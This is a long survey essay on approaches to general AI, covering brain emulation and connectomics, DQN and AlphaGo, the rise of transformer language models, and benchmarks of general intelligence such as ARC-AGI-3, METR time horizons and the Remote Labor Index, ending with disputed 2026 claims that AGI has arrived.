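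In mice, the largest map covers about a cubic millimetre. In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue", together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something impossible. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close. They recorded about 75,000 neurons while a mouse watched videos, then cut the same tissue into nearly 28,000 slices and spent six months photographing them. The map contains over 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, though people have corrected the reconstructions of only some neurons.

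In the mouse map, neurons that respond to similar things tend to connect to each other, in all the layers and areas the researchers examined. Blue Brain's method of placing synapses where neurons' branches overlap can't reproduce this pattern unless the model also includes what each neuron responds to.

### The distance to a human brain

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says that faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars at most. Shiu co-wrote it and owns shares in Eon Systems, so he has an interest in the field looking promising. But the report openly acknowledges the obstacles. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, and the best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons.

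Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. AI has since come to make far fewer tracing errors, which should considerably reduce the cost of correction. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The largest detailed scan of human brain tissue covers about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain.

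Computing power is a smaller problem. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli and colleagues) estimates that a human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, roughly ten times Frontier's speed. If the brain's electrical details matter as much as many of the 2007 workshop's participants thought, the simulation could need a thousand times more.

The hardest part of simulating a brain is working out what a neuron does from what it looks like. Researchers can slice up a dead brain of any size, given enough money, but they can't record from most of the neurons in a living human one. Zanichelli and colleagues propose learning the relationship between structure and activity in small animals, where both can be measured, and then applying it to larger brains. Nobody knows whether the relationship found in flies and fish will hold in people.

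The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that a human brain will eventually be emulated, but that this is "likely a few decades away". AI has overtaken emulation as a route to general-purpose machines, as Sandberg and Bostrom had warned it might. Emulation researchers now depend on artificial neural networks to trace the neurons in their scans.

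## Deep learning and reinforcement learning

Deep learning researchers took the rough idea of many simple connected units from neuroscience, and little else. They mostly kept whatever methods worked. This approach produced the most general AI systems so far, but the people who built them had no theory that explained why the systems worked.

In the mid-2010s, the best-known results of combining deep learning with reinforcement learning were two DeepMind programs, one that learned to play Atari video games and one that played the board game Go.

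### The Atari system

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, in the journal *Nature* in February 2015. They had described a first version in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). DQN received the screen image and the score, but not the rules of any game.

DQN is a form of Q-learning, the method that Hammer compared with NARS. The table that Q-learning normally uses would be hopeless here, because an Atari screen can show far too many different images, so DQN replaces it with a neural network. One decision goes like this:

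1. The program shrinks the last four frames to grey images of 84 by 84 pixels. It needs several frames to tell which way things are moving.
2. The network's first layers look for small patterns in the images, and later layers combine them.
3. The network puts out one number for each available action, up to 18 of them. This number, called Q, estimates the total future reward from taking that action and playing well afterwards.
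4. The program usually takes the action with the highest Q. Sometimes it acts at random instead, in case it finds something better. It does this all the time at first and a tenth of the time later.

The estimates are meaningless to begin with. The program improves them by comparing each one with a slightly better-informed estimate from a moment later. Suppose it takes action $a$ in situation $s$, gets reward $r$ and reaches situation $s'$. It then adjusts the network's connections, $\theta$, to reduce this error:

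$$L(\theta) = \left( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-) - Q(s, a; \theta) \right)^2$$

The target is the reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best next action. The factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, so later rewards count slightly less. For example, if the network estimates 2.0 for moving left, the move earns 1 point, and the best next action is worth 1.5, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5, or about 2.49, so the program raises its estimate for moving left a little. Over many such corrections, the value of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

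Two additions kept this process stable. The first was experience replay. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trained on them in order would keep overwriting what it had learned about other parts of the game. DQN instead stores its last million experiences and trains on random samples of them.

The second addition is an older copy of the network, written $\theta^-$ in the formula. The program uses this copy to calculate targets and refreshes it only every 10,000 updates. Without it, each adjustment to the network would also move the target, and errors could compound.

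Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance fell severely without replay. In the *Nature* paper's test on Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall, the full system scored about 317 points. The score fell to 241 without the older copy of the network, to 10 without replay, and to 3 without either.

DeepMind trained DQN on 49 games, with the same design and settings each time. Mnih and colleagues scored it on a scale where 0 was random play and 100 was the performance of a professional games tester. They counted scores above 75 as human level, which is a little generous, and DQN reached that level in 29 games. On the same scale, it scored 1,327 on Breakout and 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

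### Why delayed reward defeated it

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of underground rooms. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), earning the first points requires climbing down a ladder, jumping onto a pole and then a platform, climbing down another ladder, jumping over an enemy, and climbing a third ladder to a key. DQN scored no points after 200 million frames of training. A human expert scores 4,367, according to *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (2017).

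An agent that learns by trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) estimated that random play in the game reaches a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN acted mostly at random only early in training, so it could expect to find very few rewards by chance, and it replayed each experience only about eight times on average.

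Salimans and Chen illustrated the problem with a walk along a cliff, where at each step one action leads forward and the other leads over the edge. The only reward is at the far end. If the walk is 20 steps long, a program that moves at random needs on the order of 2²⁰ steps, or about a million, to reach the reward once. But if the program starts one step from the end, learns that step, and then starts a little further back each time, the number of steps needed grows only with the square of the length (20² = 400).

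They used this method on the real game, starting the program in front of the key and moving the start backwards through a recording of human play. The program scored 74,500, beating the 71,500 in the recording, but the method needed the recording and the ability to restart the game at any point. The program's average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time.

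Another approach was to reward curiosity. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) gave DQN a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, which shrank as each screen became more familiar. After 50 million frames, DQN had visited 15 rooms with the bonus and two without it. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 combined curiosity with other improvements and beat the human benchmark on every game in an enlarged set of 57. The game that took it longest required 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

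### AlphaGo

A position in Go has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so Shannon's method for perfect play would have to examine some 10³⁶⁰ sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of network that reduce this search. A policy network selects moves worth considering, and a value network estimates who is winning without playing the game to the end.

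They trained AlphaGo in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions in games that people had played online. It predicted the right move 57% of the time.
2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. The program strengthened the choices it had made in games it won and weakened those in games it lost. The copy won over 80% of its games against the original.
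3. The value network learned to predict the winner from a position. Training it on every position of the human games failed, because it memorised the results. Silver and his colleagues therefore took 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network had played against itself.

When it has to move, AlphaGo combines the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, the method that MC-AIXI-CTW used for planning. In each simulated game, it follows the move with the highest value of

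$$Q(s,a) + u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the move's average result so far, $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave it, and $N$ is how many times the search has tried it. Suppose move A has an average of 0.20, a probability of 0.6 and nine tries. Its total is 0.20 + 0.6/10, or 0.26. Move B has an average of 0.15 and a probability of 0.3, but only one try, so its total is 0.15 + 0.3/2, or 0.30. The search tries B next. B's bonus will shrink with each try, so B will need good results to stay ahead.

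When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from there. At the end of the search, it plays the move it has tried most often. The search worked better with the policy network that imitated people than with the stronger self-taught one. Silver and colleagues thought this was because people consider a wider range of good moves.

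AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. No program had previously beaten a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap, and many experts had expected that to take at least another decade.

In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in Seoul. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), by DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive Demis Hassabis, gives a game-by-game account. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth after a brilliant 78th move by Lee, and won the fifth. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to commentators but proved decisive. Google DeepMind puts the chance of each of these two moves being played at 1 in 10,000. Move 37 is good evidence that AlphaGo could do more than imitate the people it had learned from.

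### One method, many tasks

Deep learning and reinforcement learning were seen as a possible path to AGI because designers had to supply so little for each task. Experts had written Deep Blue's rules for judging chess positions by hand, while AlphaGo learned to judge Go positions from games. DQN used the same program for boxing, driving and shooting games. Other deep networks had become the leading method in speech and image recognition, and in 2012 one had nearly halved the best previous error rate in image recognition. It seemed reasonable to expect the same methods to handle harder tasks with more computing power.

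DeepMind's later programs strengthened this case. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games, and AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. Both trained a network to predict the moves a search would choose, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. MuZero, in 2019, was not given the rules. It learned to predict what it needed for planning, and the same algorithm could play both board games and Atari games.

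The same DQN method worked across many games, but DeepMind had to train a new network for each one. A network that had mastered Breakout could not play Pong. The method also needed a reliable score and an environment it could restart millions of times, which most human tasks lack.

### The comparison with human learning

The best-known critique of the time was *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman, four researchers who studied human thinking. They welcomed the results but thought the programs learned very differently from people.

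Their main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. DQN trained for the equivalent of 924 hours, while the professional tester practised for about two. The table gives scores as a percentage of the tester's:

| Player | Hours of play | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tester | about 2 | 100% |
| DQN (2015) | 924 | under 10% |
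| DQN with better replay (2016) | 2 | under 3.5% |
| The same | 116 | 19% |
| The same | 231 | 46% |
| The same, after full training | 924 | 83% |
| A further improved version (2016) | 924 | 96% |

Random play scored 1.5%. Ullman and Tenenbaum also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, each beat the tester's average within 20 minutes. These trials were informal, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

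People can also change their goals. Lake and his co-authors listed other ways to play Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, beating a friend by only a little, or touching every ice floe exactly once. A competent player could try any of these immediately, but DQN would need retraining.

Lake and colleagues thought people managed this because they build models of what causes what, rather than only learning which responses are rewarded. Even infants expect objects to be solid and people to have goals. People can also recombine familiar parts into new ideas, and they get better at learning with experience. The researchers believed machines would need these ingredients too, whether designers built them in or the machines learned them.

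The comparison was arguably unfair, because the tester brought a lifetime of experience to the game while DQN started from nothing. Lake and his colleagues agreed, and said this was their point, since a machine that learns like a person would also need to bring rich knowledge to each new task.

Some deep learning researchers hoped that enough data, tasks and computing power would supply this knowledge. Lake and his co-authors thought the idea deserved exploration but were not sure it was realistic. They suspected that adjusting the connections of a fixed network might never be enough, however much data there was, and that researchers might have to search for new network structures, as evolution had.

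They made a similar comparison for Go. By the time of the match in Seoul, AlphaGo had learned from perhaps 100 million games, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts AlphaGo's self-play games in the hundreds of thousands, but this doesn't fit the 30 million that the 2016 paper describes for the value network alone. By either estimate, AlphaGo needed many more games than Lee did.

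### A roadmap with language at the centre

Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015), three researchers linked to Facebook's AI laboratory, thought conversation was what AI still lacked. They argued in *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* that people could use a general machine only if they could tell it what they wanted. Language would also give the machine access to most of what people have written down.

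"A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence" proposed training a machine in a simple simulated world made entirely of text before letting it read the internet and talk to real people. The machine, called the Learner, starts with almost no knowledge. A scripted Teacher sets it tasks and gives rewards of 1 or −1. The Learner first earns a reward for repeating a command exactly, then for using the command to act in the world. Next, the Teacher rewards it for moving twice and tells it that this is called "move two times". It should then be able to work out "turn left three times" with little further training. Later it learns to ask for directions to an apple instead of searching at random.

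Mikolov and his co-authors wanted the Learner to store each skill in long-term memory and combine it with others. A machine that already knew how to find an apple and count to two should need at most one example to fetch two bananas. They judged existing methods "far from adequate" for this and had no design for the Learner.

They were right to choose language and to predict that people would one day program computers by talking to them. But they were wrong about the order, because the successful systems were first trained on an enormous amount of text and learned to hold a conversation afterwards.

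### From games to language models

The systems of 2026 descend from four further steps, beginning with a new network design. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a sentence one word at a time and often lost track of what came first. A transformer lets each word draw directly on the others, through a calculation called attention:

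$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query ($Q$, unrelated to the Q of DQN), a key ($K$) and a value ($V$). It scores how well one word's query matches another word's key, then divides the score by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists, to keep it from growing too large. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

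In the sentence "Anna put the trophy on the shelf and polished it", if "it" scores 3 with "trophy" and 1 with "shelf", and we ignore the other words, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The network then updates "it" with a mixture that is mostly information about the trophy. Training determines all the queries, keys and values, so nobody writes rules about pronouns. The calculation also handles all the words of a training text at once, which suits modern chips and made much larger networks practical.

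The second step was to train transformers at growing scale on one simple task, predicting the next word or piece of a word. The error for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Any text can be used for training, because the next word is the right answer.

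To predict the words after "the density of gold is", a network must have learned a fact, and a network that can do a calculation can most easily predict its last line. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the average prediction error fell smoothly as networks grew, by about 16% for each tenfold increase in the number of connections, provided that data and computing power were not the limit. The same year, OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to those numbers.

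GPT-3 continued the text it was given, which didn't always help the person who typed it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, addressed this with human ratings. People wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers. A second network learned to predict the rankings, and its predictions served as the reward for reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times bigger. The ratings also shape a model's goals, which is a separate problem.

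The fourth step was to use rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion. A program can check the answer to a mathematical problem or run tests on a piece of code. OpenAI released o1, a model trained in this way to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in January 2025. DeepSeek's model tries each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score:

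$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ is right and 0 if wrong, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. If 4 out of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training makes the whole chain of reasoning in the right attempts more likely. One version learned this way without first seeing any worked examples of reasoning, and its success rate on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

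Developers have extended this to long tasks. A model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading the results over many steps, and it may get a reward only when the finished program passes its tests. DQN failed at Montezuma's Revenge because of the same problem of delayed reward. If all 16 attempts fail, the model has nothing to learn from. But a model pre-trained on most of the internet doesn't start with random actions, so it will succeed at many tasks some of the time and can learn from those early successes, which DQN never had.

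AlphaProof, which combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Hassabis calls it the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, and says that Google's latest Gemini models use some of the same techniques. The similarity is real, though he has an obvious interest in tracing today's AI back to his company's most famous program. But the Gemini models' wide range of abilities comes mainly from learning to predict text, which played no part in AlphaGo.

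### What remains of the critique

The critique's objection about flexible goals no longer holds in general. Anyone can give a modern model a new goal in a sentence, including the odd ones on the Frostbite list, although the model may not play the game well.

Lake himself helped answer another part. In 2023 he and Marco Baroni, a co-author of the roadmap, trained a standard transformer on many small puzzles with made-up words. Given a few examples of what new words meant, it combined them in new ways about as well as people did. This is good evidence that an ordinary network can learn to recombine ideas if its training rewards doing so. The doubt about scale also looks mistaken in hindsight, though people also had to invent a new structure, the transformer.

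The gap in learning time between programs and people has closed only for some tasks. In 2021 a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores across 26 Atari games after two hours of play, by learning a model of each game and using it to plan. It still did badly at Frostbite. Tenenbaum and others built a program that learned simple games about as quickly as people, but they gave it a ready-made way of describing objects and goals. Language models learn new tasks quickly only after very long training. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and later models on far more, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13.

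*Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) suggests that people also remain better at some kinds of learning from experience. It compares AI agents with college students, 21 to 30 per game, in games whose rules neither side knows. The best students did better where success required new strategies, while the agents did better at long sequences of actions and exact calculation. After a disappointing round, people set a new personal best in the next one 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents, which more often repeated a strategy that worked fairly well. Because the top scores come from the best students in a group, they don't show that an average person would beat the agents.

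Researchers still disagree about whether networks build models of the world or only learn patterns. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict legal moves. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. But in 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported that a transformer could predict planetary orbits well without having learned Newton's law of gravity. When they trained it further to predict the forces, it produced a nonsensical law.

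The roadmap's demand for a growing memory also stands, because most models stop changing their connections when training ends.

### Building without a theory

Developers write every step of the training procedure, but they can't explain why it produces a system that copes with things it has never seen. In 2016, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on pictures with random labels. The networks learned the labels perfectly, which they could only do by memorising the whole training set. Standard theories relied on a limit to what a network could memorise, so they couldn't explain why the same networks did so well on new pictures when trained on correct labels.

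Kaplan's results were curves fitted to measurements. They predicted the average error of a larger model, but not which tasks it would be able to do. OpenAI's researchers had to test GPT-3 to find out that it could do arithmetic with small numbers.

This history is strong evidence that understanding doesn't have to come first, at least if AGI means competence at a wide range of tasks. It also means that people have to test a model to discover its abilities, because they can't infer them from its design.

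## Tests of general intelligence

Testing a machine for one ability is easier than judging how close a collection of abilities comes to general intelligence. Goertzel suggested that a robot could prove it was a finished AGI by graduating from a university, but he doubted that tests could measure partial progress, since a half-built design like CogPrime might fail them all. But a narrow system might pass a test by using a trick that is useless for anything else.

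In June 2014, at an event at the Royal Society in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was human in typed conversations of five minutes. The organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, so the judges forgave its poor English and its ignorance, and it changed the subject when it had no answer.

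### Conversation, pronouns and degrees

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. The London organisers turned this prediction into a pass mark of 30%.

Language models now do much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges talk to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been told to play a particular character, and 36% of the time when it hadn't. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" that is meant to be harder to prepare for, because the judge can design any experience and neither the machine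 nor the human subject knows in advance what it will be.

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist in Toronto, wanted a test that a machine couldn't pass by changing the subject. In 2011 he proposed questions called Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The machine has to say who "they" are. The answer is the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it becomes the demonstrators. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, but anyone who knows about councils and protests finds both versions easy.

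A contest in New York in July 2016 offered $25,000 to a program that could work out what pronouns refer to as well as people can. The first round had 60 questions, and entrants needed 90% to reach the second. The best program scored 58%, while guessing at random would have scored 45%. The organisers awarded no prize and cancelled the second round.

Only three years later, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues trained a language network that correctly answered 90% of a standard set of 273 schemas. They suspected that some of the questions were easier than they looked. For example, one schema describes a tree that crashes through a roof and asks what the owner has to get repaired. A program can answer "the roof" just because "roof" and "repaired" often appear together. When they built a larger set and filtered out questions with such clues, the best networks scored at most 79% on it, compared with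 94% for people. Later models have closed most of that gap.

Goertzel's robot student would have to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and earn a degree. In 2016 a Japanese program, the Todai Robot, beat about 80% of applicants in a mock entrance exam. Its developers still gave up on getting it into the University of Tokyo because it couldn't really understand what it read. By 2024 researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, had found that GPT-4 could correctly answer about 66% of the questions from 50 of its courses. Today's models are far stronger and could probably do the written part of many degrees, but laboratory work, group projects and several years of continuous study are harder. No machine seems to have completed a degree under Goertzel's conditions.

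### The Adams roadmap

The most detailed plan for measuring partial progress came out of a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) takes its final goal from Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer. He had argued in 2005 that real human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted one system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than a separate program for each.

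They placed scenarios, each a set of tasks in a particular setting, between a newborn's abilities and that goal. They counted seven scenarios but described only six in detail. The table adds Nilsson's goal, which their map shows as the destination.

| Scenario | What the machine has to do | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many games, including unfamiliar ones, using only the picture, sound and controls | Very good at some simple new games, unproven across the full range |
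| Preschool | Build with blocks, talk, play ball and act out roles, with a real or virtual body | Good at the language tasks, well short of a child at the physical ones |
| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum, including picture books | Largely met |
| Stories and scenes | Watch a film or play and retell it, or turn a story into a film | Partly met |
| School | Join a high-school class as an avatar, learn from the textbook and get on with the pupils | Can do the schoolwork, social side untested |
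| Coffee | Make coffee in a stranger's house | Not met |
| Employment | Learn most of the jobs that people do for pay | Not met |

In one preschool task, Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is watching, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. The machine has to say where Sam will think the ball is. Language models now answer questions like this easily, but in another task on the same list, a teacher moves a robot's body into a pose and the robot must later repeat it from memory.

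The coffee test began as a doubt. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, said in 2007 that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and colleagues turned this into a set of rules:

- The robot knocks at the door, explains itself and waits for an invitation to come in. It has to react sensibly if it has the wrong house.
- It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment. It can ask the householder questions, but nobody may help it physically.
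- It makes the coffee to the householder's taste, using whatever is there, and serves it in another room. If parts are missing, it has to know that a drip pot works without its top and a percolator doesn't.

They thought most 10-year-olds could do this after a week of practice in different homes. They also thought cheating would be extremely hard, because programming a robot for every kitchen would cost more than building one that could learn.

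So far they have been right, as no robot appears to have done the whole test in a stranger's house, though recent systems have each covered part of it. In 2025 a robot from the company Physical Intelligence tidied kitchens in homes it had never seen, and another of the company's robots made espresso for 13 hours on a machine it had practised with. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a website that tracks AI milestones, lists Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a humanoid robot's whole body, among the advances of July 2026.

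Adams and colleagues saw that someone could pass any list of tasks by writing a narrow program for each one and adding a "big switch statement", a few lines of code that pick the right program. To prevent this, they proposed using a few dozen fairly broad tasks without fixing the setting in advance, so that a machine would have to cope with any preschool or any textbook. They also suggested rough milestones. A system that did well in 25% of their areas of competence, across several scenarios, would be "interesting", 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be "almost there". These percentages treat every area as equally hard, but the history of AI since then suggests that they aren't, since machines learned to write essays long before they could reliably load a dishwasher.

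The switch statement is a smaller worry with language models, because one network does most of the tasks. The equivalent worry today is contamination, in which a model has trained on questions very similar to those in the test.

### Learning a new game without instructions

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test in 2019 to avoid this problem. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes the test, called the Abstract Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), in which a machine sees a few examples of coloured squares changing on a grid and has to work out the rule. Every puzzle has a new rule. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently someone learns a new skill, so he considers a skill learned from millions of examples to be weak evidence of it.

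The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal and plan. When it came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% and people scored 100%, according to Harvey's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (2026). By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels and invented its own shorthand for the rules of each game.

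Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard program, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with a program that also preserved its private reasoning between requests. Much of the difference therefore came from memory. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, points out that Astra also discards its shorthand after each task and can't build on it in the next.

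### How long a task AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A model with a 12-hour horizon may take much less than 12 hours to finish a task of that length.

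METR's staff first time people on a large set of tasks, most of them in software. Each model then tries every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and they fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Huxiu reports that Astra has horizons of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%, which makes $\beta$ about 0.6. On this curve, Astra would complete about a third of the tasks that take a person 40 hours.

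The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Those tasks have answers that a program can check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much weaker results. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. This fits how developers train models, since reinforcement learning works best where success is easy to check.

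The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by at most 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

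Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raises a more basic objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, so a large gap would be expected if models depend on clear instructions and checkable answers. But Naam did not use METR's own measurements, so his comparison is better evidence against extrapolating the chart than against the chart itself.

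### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to Nilsson's test. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the freelancer's brief and files, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

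The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of GPT-6 Astra. This is very fast progress on work that somebody had paid for, but more than half of the projects are still undone, and the index excludes physical jobs and work that involves talking to the client.

Running a business seems harder for an AI than finishing a project. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved employees' leave too readily, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

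### A score for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) returns to tests of human intelligence and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Psychologists have used more than a century of test results to work out which mental abilities tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from the leading theory of these groupings, chose tasks for each, and scored each ability out of 10, so that a total of 100 means AGI.

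| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. Developers often compensate by putting a long record of past work into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues think this workaround hides the weakness. They also warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would still have a kind of amnesia. The total doesn't reflect this because it adds the ten scores together,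 whereas multiplying them would give GPT-5 zero.

*A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that weighting abilities equally is a choice, and it deliberately excludes physical skills. A machine could therefore score 100 and still fail the coffee test. GPT-5 is well behind the models of late 2026, so its score of 57 is a poor guide to current AI.

### Whether AGI already exists

On 3 September 2026, at the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era." Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which runs the AGI conferences, notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and says that no generally accepted test exists.

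OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Kagi News, *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate*, 2026). Astra doesn't meet that definition on the available evidence, since it matched professionals on only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brockman seems to have meant something looser. He said he personally thought "we're there", but according to Huxiu he also called AGI a concept of mission and spirit. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads his words as a claim about how people will later see this period, and points out that OpenAI made no formal declaration. Both companies also profit if people believe AGI is here.

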